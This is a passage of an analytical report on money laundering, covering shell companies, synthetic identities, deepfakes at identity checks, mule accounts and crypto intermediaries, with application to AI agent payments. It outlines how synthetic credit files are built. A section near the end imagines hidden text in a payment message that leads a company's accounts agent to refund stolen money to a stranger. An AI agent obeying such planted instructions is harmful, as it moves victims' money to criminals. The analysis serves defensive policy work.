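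A shell company is of limited use to a launderer without a bank account, so the researchers next approached banks. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe how they incorporated real companies in places associated with different risks. A company from Australia or New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. They chose the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for secrecy, and Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption. For terrorism risk they chose Pakistan, where they formed a trust but were still waiting for a company after two years. Some emails to banks also said that the owner would not disclose his identity. The researchers varied the stated turnover between $500,000, $3 million and $30 million to test whether banks would relax their standards for a richer customer.

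The researchers sent 15,563 requests for accounts to about 5,000 banks and received 3,532 replies, or 22.7%. They classified each reply as a refusal, as compliant if the bank asked for proof of the beneficial owner's identity, or as non-compliant if the bank never asked, even after follow-up questions.

Risk made little difference to how banks responded, and much less than 116 scholars had predicted before the results came in. Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore Pakistani applicants and those who demanded secrecy. But banks that were willing to open an account did not ask risky applicants for more proof than safe ones, although closer scrutiny of risky customers is the central principle of the international rules. Requests from the two offshore centres received fewer compliant replies than those from Australia and New Zealand. Turnover made no significant difference. The later published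 version, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025), in *Banking Bad?*, reports a small but detectable response to risk and still none to reward.

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that the documents had to belong to the real owner, so the research assistant who sent the email could apparently have supplied a passport that was not the owner's. Findley and colleagues blame routine, because a bank can easily tell staff to collect a passport from every applicant, but it is hard to write a standard instruction for finding out who controls a company.

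The bank results need some caution because they measure replies to emails rather than accounts opened, and a bank that asked for too little at first might have asked for more later. Some of the banks that didn't reply may have been screening out a suspicious customer, but roughly 75% of them had also ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry, so most probably just don't answer such emails. The experiments are still better evidence of ordinary practice than enforcement cases are, because the researchers chose whom to contact without knowing who had done anything wrong.

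### How an invented person gets a credit history

A shell company at least has a real owner to find, whereas a synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and false details. The Federal Reserve's 2021 definition covers any combination of personal details used to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. In ordinary identity theft, the criminal impersonates someone who exists.

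Synthetic identities in the United States usually rely on a Social Security number. Congress created the numbers to track earnings for pensions, but lenders came to use them to match borrowers with credit files. A typical synthetic identity pairs a real number, often a child's, with an invented name and date of birth. When the invented person first applies for credit, the lender finds no file and usually refuses. But the application can cause a credit bureau to open a file, which the next lender then finds. Repaying small loans on time improves the credit score, as does becoming an authorised user on another person's well-managed credit card. After months or years, the criminal borrows as much as possible and disappears.

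Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number indicated a place, so a lender could notice that a number did not fit the borrower's history. The government then began assigning the numbers at random, which made these mismatches harder to spot.

In 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a ring that had done this on a large scale. According to the prosecutors, its members invented more than 7,000 identities, obtained tens of thousands of credit cards and used more than 1,800 mailing addresses. They fabricated credit information to raise the identities' credit scores, and ran cards through sham businesses that they controlled. Confirmed losses were about $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per identity. The ring had about four identities for every address, so, as at Danske, the fakes were easier to detect as a group than individually.

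Identity theft normally comes to light because the victim receives a bill or a debt collector's letter. An invented person cannot complain, and a child whose Social Security number is in use may not find out until they apply for credit, which may be a decade away. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably for a while and then stopped, like any other bad debtor. If the lender writes the debt off as a credit loss, nobody investigates a fraud or files a suspicious activity report.

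### The Social Security check and the loss estimates

Congress responded in 2018 by ordering the Social Security Administration to build an electronic service that financial firms could use to check customers' details. The service, known as eCBSV, began in 2020. With the customer's consent, a firm submits a name, date of birth and Social Security number, and learns whether the three match the government's records.

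This is a strong test of whether an identity exists. An invented name attached to a child's number should fail it, however good the credit history. But the service can't show that the applicant is the person in the record. Someone who steals a complete, genuine set of details will pass, and so will someone who pays a real person to apply. Wider use of the check should push criminals from invented identities toward stolen or borrowed ones.

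Nobody knows how much synthetic identities cost lenders. A 2019 Federal Reserve paper repeated a consultancy's estimate of $6 billion for 2016, and the fraud detection firm FiVerity estimated $20 billion for 2020. The credit bureau TransUnion published a much lower figure in 2025, about $3.3 billion, but it measured money at risk rather than money already lost. It covered lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities on car loans, credit cards, store cards and personal loans.

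Such estimates generally depend on a model to identify borrowers who probably never existed, because lenders have no confirmed list. The model will count immigrants with thin credit files or people whose numbers contain a typing error if its criteria are too broad, and miss the best fakes if they are too narrow. Many of the estimates also come from companies that sell fraud detection. The estimates support the view that the problem costs billions, but they are a poor guide to whether it is growing. They also measure losses from unpaid credit, so they may not include an invented customer used only to move criminal money through an account.

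### Deepfakes at the identity check

Many banks now open accounts remotely by asking the applicant to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. Software compares the two and looks for signs that a live person is present. Fraudsters use deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people, to try to fool this check.

*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (FATF, 2025) describes criminals in one country who collected stolen identity documents and blended the victims' details with their own. They used these hybrid identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another country, fraudsters broadcast a fake news report about a share offering and moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency wallets. They had used deepfakes to pass the wallet provider's identity checks, and their synthetic identities made it harder for investigators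 to find the wallets' owners.

These cases show that deepfakes can defeat remote checks, but FATF does not report the number of attempts or the success rate for either country. The two cases it gives for the first country, a fake video conference that cost a company $25 million and a call centre for romance scams, involved deceiving victims rather than opening accounts. FATF says more generally that making a convincing deepfake used to take expertise and resources, but anyone with a smartphone can now do it within minutes.

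Defenders also use AI. FATF also describes a financial institution that became suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background strongly resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. Whoever made the photographs seems to have reused material, just as the New Jersey ring reused addresses. A forger with a good image generator can avoid this mistake fairly easily, but avoiding every shared address, device and payment pattern is harder.

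### The United States stops asking most companies who owns them

While fake identities were getting cheaper, the United States gave up most of a new requirement for companies to disclose their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Its lead House sponsor had campaigned for it outside 650 Fifth Avenue, a Manhattan office building whose concealed Iranian ownership had led to a forfeiture case in 2008. Gibson Dunn reports that the case ended in March 2026 with a settlement that will pay about $318 million to victims of Iranian state-sponsored terrorism.

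Companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in 2024, and the agency expected about 32 million to file. After a series of lawsuits, it issued an interim rule in March 2025 that limited the requirement to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, so American shell companies no longer have to report their owners. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but they can no longer expect to check most of the answers against a federal record.

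How much this matters is debatable, because owners filed the reports themselves and FinCEN did not verify them, so a determined launderer could have lied. The Danske case suggests that unverified filings are still useful. Britain's companies register accepted almost anything at the time, but the whistleblower could use it because what customers had told the register about their business did not match their bank records. Lying is harder for someone who has to file in several places, because the lies have to be consistent. Britain has since become stricter, and in November 2025 it began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities.

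### A valid credential for an unknown owner

Several companies want agents to carry credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a particular agent belongs to a particular principal. Such a credential is no more reliable than the check on the principal.

Suppose a launderer controls a shell company called Larch Consulting through a nominee director. The director registers Larch with an agent platform, which confirms that the director's passport is genuine and the company exists, then issues credentials to 400 agents. When agent 212 pays a supplier, the wallet company can verify from the signature that the agent belongs to Larch. Nobody has forged anything, but the wallet company knows no more about the launderer than Danske's correspondent knew about the people behind the British shell companies.

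The platform checked the person who signed up rather than the person in control. Findley and colleagues found the same mistake in about a third of the banks' identity requests. The mistake is easy to make with agents because the person who signs up may well be a developer or an employee who is authorized to do so. A platform that wants customers to start within minutes will be tempted to check nothing beyond the sign-up.

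### Cheap agents and expensive identities

Software makes additional agents nearly free, but an identity that passes the checks still costs money, and this difference matters for how platforms set their limits. In a hypothetical case, a launderer pays $2,000 for an identity that passes and one cent for each agent credential, and wants to move $500,000 a day.

| Rule | Identities needed | Agents needed | Launderer's set-up cost |
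|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a day for each agent | 1 | 100 | $2,001 |
| $5,000 a day for each principal | 100 | 100 | $200,001 |

A limit on each agent hardly affects the launderer, but a limit on each principal makes the identity check worth about a hundred times as much. Honest companies may run thousands of agents and pay out far more than $5,000 a day, so a workable limit would have to be higher for customers who have been checked more thoroughly. The platform would also need to total the payments for each beneficial owner, or the launderer could get around the limit by registering four companies instead of one.

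The same applies to removing bad customers. If a platform revokes agent 212's credential but leaves Larch's account open, the launderer loses only one cent. If it closes Larch's account but not those of the owner's other companies, it repeats what happened at Danske in 2012.

All this depends on identities staying expensive. AI seems to be lowering the cost of some parts of an identity much faster than others.

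| Part of the identity | What AI makes cheaper | What stays costly |
|---|---|---|
| A face and voice for a remote check | deepfakes, within minutes | getting past stronger checks that a live person is present, or appearing in person |
| Invoices, a website and a business history | producing them in bulk | keeping them consistent with registers and real trading partners |
| A credit or payment record | the work of running many accounts at once | months of waiting, and some real money |
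| A match with government records | very little | details that belong to a real person |

The third row may change the most. The New Jersey ring had roughly 390 identities for every person charged, and someone had to collect the post, make the payments and keep track of the identities. An agent could do much of this work for thousands of invented people at once. It can't create a two-year-old credit file today, but a criminal willing to wait could use it to start many files now.

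AI is therefore probably lowering the cost of an identity that passes a quick remote check much more than the cost of one that must match an official record and belong to the person presenting it. Reliable figures on what criminals pay for verified identities would test this most directly, but none seem to exist. If these stricter checks become common, the cheapest option may be to pay a real person for the use of their identity, as launderers already do with mule accounts.

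### Prediction: registries will fill with good paperwork for the wrong principals

Once registration gives agents useful access to payments, agent registries will collect many well-documented entries whose principals are invented, are shell companies with hidden owners, or are real people whose identities were lent or stolen. Danske and the lenders that the New Jersey ring deceived checked one applicant's papers at a time and earned money from each customer they accepted, while the real owner could stay hidden. Agent platforms meet the same conditions, and they may process applications faster and with fewer staff than any bank.

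The comparison fails in two ways. Danske kept its Estonian accounts on a separate computer system, which made oversight from Copenhagen harder, while a registry built for software could search all its entries for shared owners, addresses and devices. Such searches would seriously hinder anyone registering fakes in bulk, provided the registry's operator is willing to lose the customers they expose. Criminals may also skip registries, because an agent can already pay from a stablecoin wallet that nobody has linked to a name. A false principal is therefore worth buying only if unregistered agents face refusals or low limits.

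The evidence so far is indirect. FATF's cases show deepfakes and synthetic identities passing the kind of remote check that a platform would probably use. FATF also describes a scenario, not tied to a particular case, in which a professional launderer's agents use synthetic or borrowed identities to make many small payments. No confirmed example of a registry full of false principals has emerged, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because Hodge found that most operators of agents on public blockchains do not register them.

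The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2030, independent auditors traced random samples of principals in the largest registries that control access to payments and found that at least 99% were real, had knowingly registered and had named their true owners. It would also be wrong, and in the way that matters most for enforcement, if investigators of laundering through registered agents usually found that the person in control had been listed in the registry from the start.

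## Mule accounts and instant payments, 2010–2026

A criminal who can't get an invented customer past a bank's identity checks can use a real person's account instead. An account that a criminal uses this way to receive and pass on criminal money is called a mule account, and its holder a mule. The bank has usually identified the mule correctly, and the account may have looked ordinary for years before the criminal money arrived.

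### How gangs recruit mules and use them up

Many mules believe they have a real job. Around 2010, recruiters offered work from home as a "clearing agent" or "account manager" for a foreign firm, according to Microsoft's Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). The mule received a transfer, typically just under $10,000, kept about a tenth as commission and urgently sent the rest abroad through a service such as Western Union. The journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer. The bank then froze the account and the gang moved on to another mule.

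Other mules knew what they were doing. The trade publication SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary exchange visas and used fake passports to open accounts that received stolen money. In September 2010 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged 37 people over thefts of this kind, in which a gang used Zeus malware to get into victims' accounts.

Mules are hard for a gang to manage. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives a large sum may keep it, and that moving money through an account quickly makes the account's purpose obvious to the bank. But if the gang moves the money slowly, a victim may complain before it has finished.

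### Why mules are scarcer than stolen passwords

Florêncio and Herley argue that the supply of mules limits online theft much more than the supply of stolen passwords does. They start from an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. If anyone with a password could easily send money untraceably and irreversibly, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a secret account, claim fraud and collect a refund. Banks could not survive this, so such transfers must be hard to make with a password alone. Banks mostly let a password move money only in ways they can reverse, and ask for identification or a signature before sending money irreversibly.

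A mule gets around this by accepting a reversible transfer and then making an irreversible one. With a $9,000 theft and a 10% commission, the balances change as follows.

| Person | Before the victim notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

So the thief really takes the mule's money. If the mule has none, a bank bears the loss. Letting a customer send recently arrived money abroad is therefore a risk for the bank, much like making a loan.

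Stolen banking passwords were more plentiful than mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 of them in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. If each mule handles one transfer, a gang would need 300,000 mules to use a year's worth. The security company RSA wrote in a blog post that there was no cash without mules.

Criminals' choice of targets supports the argument. PayPal handled $12 billion in payments in 2007, and 40% of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away their passwords, targeted it. Less than 1% targeted the four largest American investment firms, which managed over $4 trillion. One of those firms, Fidelity, asked only for a username and password, but getting money out of a Fidelity account was much harder than getting it out of a PayPal account. PayPal's huge number of users may explain part of the difference.

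The price of stolen passwords is weaker evidence. Sellers offered them for 5% of the account balance or less, which makes sense if emptying the account is the difficult part. But Florêncio and Herley concede that nobody had observed a sale, and they had previously attributed the low prices to the number of cheats in these markets. They also limit their conclusions to American consumers' bank accounts.

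### Two hundred accounts a month

Suppose a gang wants to move $1 million a month, and each account handles $5,000 before the bank closes it. The gang needs 200 new accounts every month, however many passwords it has. It would need 400 if banks closed each account after $2,500, and only 50 if each account lasted until it had handled $20,000.

How long a mule account lasts depends partly on the crime. When the money is stolen, a victim eventually complains and the bank traces the transfer to the mule. Drug money has no such victim, so the bank has to detect the account on its own.

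Chinese laundering networks have become important to Mexican drug cartels. The networks take the cartels' dollars in the United States and pay them in pesos in Mexico. They sell the dollars to Chinese customers who want to get around China's limit on moving money abroad, generally $50,000 a year, and who pay in yuan inside China. The cartels' money never has to cross a border. In August 2025 FinCEN reported that financial firms had flagged as suspicious about $312 billion in transactions possibly linked to these networks between 2020 and 2024. The networks' account holders include Chinese students in the United States, whose deposits may be far too large for their stated income. A bank can spot this by comparing the deposits with the customer's file, but no victim will alert it.

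### Three banks behind most of the spam

Scarce accounts also limited criminals who sold goods through spam. In 2010 computer scientists ordered medicines, fake watches and pirated software from shops advertised this way, and traced which banks received the card payments. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. A seller who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, but a new account for accepting cards took days or weeks to arrange.

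The researchers' later purchases showed that when a seller's account disappeared after a brand owner complained to the card networks, the seller's next successful sale rarely went through the same bank. Sellers of pirated software struggled badly, and some closed. But most sellers found another bank, and many online pharmacies began to describe their sales to the card networks as something else, such as groceries. The pressure worked best when brand owners pursued every new account.

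### Instant payment leaves less time for recall

Slow payments used to give banks time to recover stolen money. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts that Krebs reported in 2010 and 2011, all from small American organisations. The thieves took about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

In 2008, Britain introduced Faster Payments, which usually moves money between banks within seconds. The US Federal Reserve launched its own instant service, FedNow, in 2023. If a thief takes £8,000 at 9 a.m. and the victim calls the bank at noon, the bank can probably stop a transfer that takes until the next day. With an instant transfer, the money may have moved from the first mule account to three others by 9:02, and their holders may have converted it into cryptocurrency by 9:10.

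Sending firms in Britain now recover only 16% of the value of the scam claims they have to reimburse, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned. Comparing this with the American cases exaggerates the effect of speed, because a journalist selected those cases, which were thefts from organisations, while the British figure covers scams on consumers. Good figures from before and after instant payments don't seem to exist. Speed also matters little if the victim notices late. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, and by then a slow payment would be gone too.

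Instant payment also changed what a mule has to do. In 2010, mules had to go to a Western Union counter and sign for the transfer. A mule with a banking app can hand over the login and let another person, or software, run the account.

### Britain makes the receiving firm pay half

Until recently, the bank that held the mule account usually lost nothing from a scam unless the mule left it with a debt. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a bank transfer. The victim's firm normally pays within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. Reimbursement is limited to £85,000 per claim, and firms can deduct up to £100 from most claims. They can also refuse customers who were not careful enough. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

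The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the losses the rule covers. They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, so there is little sign that customers have become reckless.

The rule's effect on fraud matters more for mule accounts. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The sharpest change was among the firms that received the scam money. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much of it as the best, relative to their total payments. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all. The falls at the worst firms seem too large to be mainly chance, although firms with unusually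 bad figures often improve anyway.

Interviews with the firms support this. One firm outside an earlier voluntary scheme said the prospect of paying claims led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It began holding riskier payments and monitoring incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Another firm said the industry had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

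It is hard to attribute the 21% to the rule, because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no control group, and firms were also responding to other pressures. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objects that this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts cases when firms close the claim, while Frontier Economics counted scams when the payment happened and included only those reported within six months. Counting by payment date is the better way to test a rule with a start date, but the six-month limit leaves out many of the slowest scams, so the first year's data are of little use for judging investment fraud.

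Some of the fraud probably moved to international transfers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though these had been growing before the rule. Frontier Economics put the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after firms' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the range falls to −£4 million to £8 million, even after adding an estimate for scams not yet reported.

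Treatment of claims also still varies by firm. Reimbursement rates for all scam losses, including those outside the rule, ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently. The PSR plans to consult before the end of 2026 on making treatment more consistent.

### Asking the other bank

A mule's bank often can't tell that incoming money is stolen, but the victim's bank may be able to. Florêncio and Herley suggested in 2010 that before a bank lets a customer make an irreversible transfer, it should ask the banks that recently sent money to the account whether anything looked wrong. These checks could expose a mule weeks before the victim would have noticed the theft.

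American banks have long hesitated to share such suspicions for fear of being sued. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that voluntarily share information about possible laundering, and on 12 June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance on how this applies to fraud. According to Gibson Dunn, institutions can share a suspicion of fraud in real time, without identifying specific proceeds. They can also share information about failed attempts, which should help them find a mule account before it receives any money.

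The guidance removes an excuse for not sharing information but doesn't require firms to share it. In Britain, where firms now have money at stake, cooperation has improved only in some areas. Frontier Economics found that smaller firms doubted the benefits would justify the cost, and that efforts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled. An agent platform may know that a hundred of its customers' agents have just received the same strange instruction, but if it isn't a financial institution, it probably can't rely on the American protection.

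### FATF's scenarios of agents running mule accounts

In its 2025 paper on AI, FATF describes a scheme that automates recruiting and managing mules. In the scheme, AI agents spread payments across hundreds of mule accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites, using deepfakes whenever a bank checks an account holder's identity. FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases but doesn't identify them, so this one may be hypothetical.

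| Part of the scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes pass remote identity checks | observed in the cases FATF describes |
| Launderers move money through many people's accounts | observed often, with people in charge |
| Software spreads payments across hundreds of accounts | possible with ordinary scripts, but not tied to a named case |
| AI agents recruit and manage the account holders | no identified case |
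| AI agents run a whole laundering operation with little supervision | conjecture, which FATF presents as a potential risk |

Even if the scenario is accurate, it doesn't show that agents have overcome the shortage of accounts. By the earlier arithmetic, a gang run by people would also need hundreds of accounts to move millions of dollars a month.

### What agents would make cheaper

An agent could take over most of a mule handler's job. It could watch 200 accounts at once, move money as soon as it arrives and write to each mule in the mule's own language. FATF warns that launderers could train models on records of normal payments to imitate them, which might help each account stay open longer.

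The table uses invented costs for the gang that moves $1 million a month.

| Case | Passed per account | Accounts a month | Cost to obtain each | Cost to run each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $5,000 | 200 | $500 | $300 | $160,000 |
| Agents run the accounts | $5,000 | 200 | $500 | $10 | $102,000 |
| Agents also recruit, at half the cost | $5,000 | 200 | $250 | $10 | $52,000 |
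| The same, but banks close accounts twice as fast | $2,500 | 400 | $250 | $10 | $104,000 |

Lower running costs help a gang that uses mule accounts, but nearly all its remaining costs then come from obtaining the accounts. Banks can undo much of the gain by closing accounts sooner, so that the gang has to replace them more often.

The main uncertainty is whether recruitment would also get cheaper. Recruiting is largely persuasion by message, and language models are good at that. If mules were scarce in 2010 because recruiters lacked time, agents could end the shortage. But a mule who has lost one account will struggle to open another, because American banks check a shared database of customers' past problems. There are also only so many people willing or naive enough to lend an account. I suspect agents will noticeably lower the price of an account without making accounts plentiful, but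 nobody has good data on this.

Agents would also make it practical to steal amounts so small that victims might overlook them, though Florêncio and Herley doubt that this would work. Stealing $10,000 in $10 transfers takes 1,000 transfers, and there is an even chance that all of them go unnoticed only if the chance of detection is below about 0.07% per transfer. Software makes the transfers cheaper but no less noticeable. However, an agent could spread them over many victims and accounts, so that one complaint would expose only a small part of the operation.

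### A hijacked agent as an unwitting mule

A hijacked AI agent could do what the "clearing agents" of 2010 did. Suppose a furniture company's accounts agent can receive payments and issue refunds. It receives $4,800 stolen from a stranger's bank account, along with a message that describes the money as an overpayment and contains hidden text telling the agent to refund it to a different account. The agent does so. When the stranger's bank reverses the transfer, the company loses $4,800, just as the mule in the earlier example lost $8,100.

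This would attract criminals because the company's account is genuine, has years of history and costs nothing to recruit. If the same trick worked on a popular agent used by 10,000 companies, the supply of mule accounts could increase suddenly. That is probably the most serious challenge to the bottleneck argument.

Hijacking an agent for use as a mule is harder than it sounds. Many agents can only make purchases with a card token or prepaid wallet, so they can't forward incoming money to a stranger's bank account. A rule that refunds go back only to the account that paid would completely prevent the scheme in the furniture example. A platform can also fix a weakness in its agents for all its customers at once, while a bank has no such fix for customers who are easily deceived. And an attacker who controls a company's agent may find it simpler to steal the company's own money. No public case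 seems to involve an agent hijacked for use as a mule.

### Prediction: the receiving account will remain the best point of control

When AI agents make payments, the receiving account will still be the best place to stop criminal money, and making the receiving firm share the loss will still work. Online theft depended on mule accounts because criminals could easily get more passwords and make more payments, but had to replace each account after a few uses. Receiving firms did too little to stop mule accounts when others bore most of the loss. Both conditions largely hold for agent payments through banks, exchanges and wallet companies, because agents help criminals make payments much more than they help them get accounts approved by regulated firms.

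The comparison does not hold for stablecoin wallets that criminals control directly. Anyone can create thousands of these, and there is no firm to share a loss. The scarce account is then the one at the exchange where the criminal converts stablecoins into ordinary money, perhaps many transfers later. If criminals can spend the stablecoins without converting them, there may be no scarce account.

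Loss-sharing also depends on a victim making a claim, so it gives banks little reason to look for accounts that Chinese laundering networks use for drug money. Handling a claim through a process designed for losses of hundreds of pounds would cost far more than a payment of a few cents. The British rule covers consumers who were deceived into paying, so it may not cover a payment where only the agent was deceived.

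The British results are the best evidence for the prediction, though they come from payments by people. Other countries have reason to try something similar, since 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those FATF has assessed, consider fraud a major laundering risk (FATF, 2026). No country seems to have tested loss-sharing on agent payments.

The prediction about receiving accounts would be wrong if, by the end of 2030, investigations of thefts through agent payments showed that criminals received and spent most of the money without it passing through an account at a bank, exchange or wallet company. It would also be wrong if mule accounts became so cheap that closing them faster no longer reduced the amount stolen. The prediction about loss-sharing would be wrong if a regulator extended it to agent payments and, after two years, fraud had fallen no more at the receiving firms covered by the rule than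 at similar firms outside it.

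## Digital currencies, fintech intermediaries and software without an owner, 2013–2026

A regulator can make a firm share losses or close accounts only if the law counts that firm as a financial business. Digital payment firms have often disputed their status, whereas nobody doubted that HSBC was a bank. In American law, they mostly dispute whether they are money transmitters, roughly businesses that accept money or a substitute from one person and pass it on to another. FinCEN's definition also includes "any other person engaged in the transfer of funds", as Mondaq's *New FinCEN Guidance for Cryptocurrency and Blockchain Businesses* notes.

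Money transmitters must register with FinCEN and run an AML programme, and most states also require a licence. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code makes it a felony to run such a business without registering or without a required licence. It separately prohibits transmitting money that the business knows to be criminal proceeds.

### Liberty Reserve kept the balances and checked nobody

Liberty Reserve, a Costa Rican company, issued its own digital currency from 2006 and kept every customer's balance on its own computers. Customers had to give only a name, an email address and a birthday to open an account, according to CNN's *Creator of online money Liberty Reserve gets 20 years in prison* (2016). An undercover investigator opened one as "Joe Bogus" of "Completely Made Up City" and told the company that the account was for cocaine.

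Liberty Reserve's customers bought and sold its currency through independent exchangers, many of them in lightly supervised countries, instead of depositing money with the company directly. Liberty Reserve therefore had no banking records that could identify its customers.

American prosecutors shut down Liberty Reserve in May 2013. Its founder, Arthur Budovsky, had moved the business offshore and renounced his American citizenship (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Spain arrested him and extradited him to New York, where he admitted laundering between $250 million and $550 million, according to OCCRP's *Digital Currency Banker Sentenced to 20 Years for ‘Unprecedented’ Money Laundering*. The judge sentenced him to 20 years, ordered him to forfeit $122 million and fined him $500,000. The company's technology chief got five years for conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

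The amount of money Liberty Reserve handled seems uncertain, since CNN gives $6 billion and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Technology Officer of Liberty Reserve Sentenced to Five Years in Prison* gives more than $16 billion. But the legal question was fairly easy, because the company held all the balances and could have stopped any transfer.

### FinCEN asks who controls the money

Two months before the Liberty Reserve arrests, FinCEN published guidance that divided participants in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Someone who buys virtual currency to spend it is a user and does not have to register. Exchangers, which trade virtual currency for customers, and administrators, which issue and redeem it, are generally money transmitters.

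These categories did not settle the status of wallet companies, so in 2019 FinCEN published longer guidance with four questions about them. Covington's *FinCEN Issues Guidance to Synthesize Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currency* (2019) lists the questions, and the table applies them to three kinds of wallet.

| Question | Hosted wallet | Unhosted wallet | Wallet needing two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
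| Who owns the value? | the customer | the customer | the customer |
| Where is it stored? | in an account with the provider | in the customer's own wallet | in the customer's own wallet |
| Does the owner deal directly with the payment system? | no | yes | yes, but needs a second signature |
| Does the provider have total independent control? | yes | no | no |
| Is the provider a money transmitter? | yes | no | no, if it only supplies the wallet and the second signature |

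Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* points out that the answers do not depend on the technology. But Katten's *FinCEN Publishes Guidance Pertaining to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies* notes that FinCEN did not say how to weigh the questions against each other. This omission matters little for an ordinary hosted wallet, where all the answers lead to the same conclusion.

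The guidance does not clearly settle whether a platform that runs an AI agent has total independent control over the money the agent spends. Mao and colleagues describe frameworks in which the language model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Suppose a platform runs such an agent on its own servers for a design firm. The firm owns the money and sets the budget but never deals with the payment system. The platform says it can't use the key, but it can change the software that does, which may be equivalent to using the key itself.

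The two-key wallet gives a platform an easier way to stay outside the rules. If the customer's agent holds one key and the platform holds the other, the platform is not a money transmitter. It therefore has no AML duty to look for criminal payments, even though it can veto any payment.

The 2019 guidance also covers programs that run on a blockchain. If such a program transmits money, FinCEN says the program, its owners or operators, or both may be money transmitters. The program itself probably could not register or pay a fine.

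### Binance held the money and did not register

Binance, which opened in 2017 and soon became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, held its customers' coins and served many Americans. That made it a money transmitter on any reading of FinCEN's guidance, but it did not register with the agency. For years it let customers open accounts with only an email address. FinCEN found well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported, but the exchange had never filed a suspicious activity report. After Binance said in 2019 that it would block American customers, it helped some of the largest ones stay by concealing their locations.

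In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to charges that included running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Prosecutors said its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Zhao pleaded guilty to an AML offence, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

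Binance made much the same mistake as Liberty Reserve, a decade later and after explicit guidance. But Binance had many honest customers and survived the penalty. A young company that expected the same treatment might reasonably conclude that it should grow before registering.

### Synapse kept the list of whose money was whose

Synapse, an American company, connected banks with consumer finance apps. The apps' customers saw what looked like personal bank accounts, but their money was in pooled accounts at Evolve Bank & Trust and several other banks. Synapse kept the ledger that recorded each customer's share.

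Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's systems and froze payments, which cut more than 100,000 people off from their money. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported in June that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held about $180 million. If the banks had divided that money in proportion to what each customer was owed, customers would have received about 68 cents on the dollar.

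They could not easily do even that. Suppose a bank's pool contains $900, and the ledger lists $600 for Ann and $400 for Ben. The missing $100 may be at another bank, or the ledger may omit one of Ben's withdrawals. If the bank pays Ann in full before it knows which, it may be giving her Ben's money. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none had.

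The Synapse case was about record-keeping, and the trustee could explain the problems without finding any laundering. But a bank that can't tell whose money it holds can't properly check the owners. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve its AML programme and its control of fintech partners. That September the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed requiring banks that hold pooled customer money to keep accurate records of each customer's share and reconcile them daily.

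The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later imposed a $1 penalty on Synapse. The company had no money left, and a nominal penalty allowed its victims to claim from a federal fund. A licence would not have changed this unless it had required Synapse to hold capital or keep better books.

An agent platform with one large stablecoin wallet could fail in the same way. The public ledger would show the wallet's total but not each principal's share. Giving every principal a separate wallet would mostly solve the problem and is easy to do in software.

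### Tornado Cash had no one who could change it

Liberty Reserve, Binance and Synapse were companies that could be sued, but Tornado Cash was a set of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that can hold and release cryptocurrency. A user deposited a fixed amount into a pool shared with other users and later withdrew the same amount to a new address. The contracts could confirm that the person withdrawing had made an earlier deposit without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change the pools.

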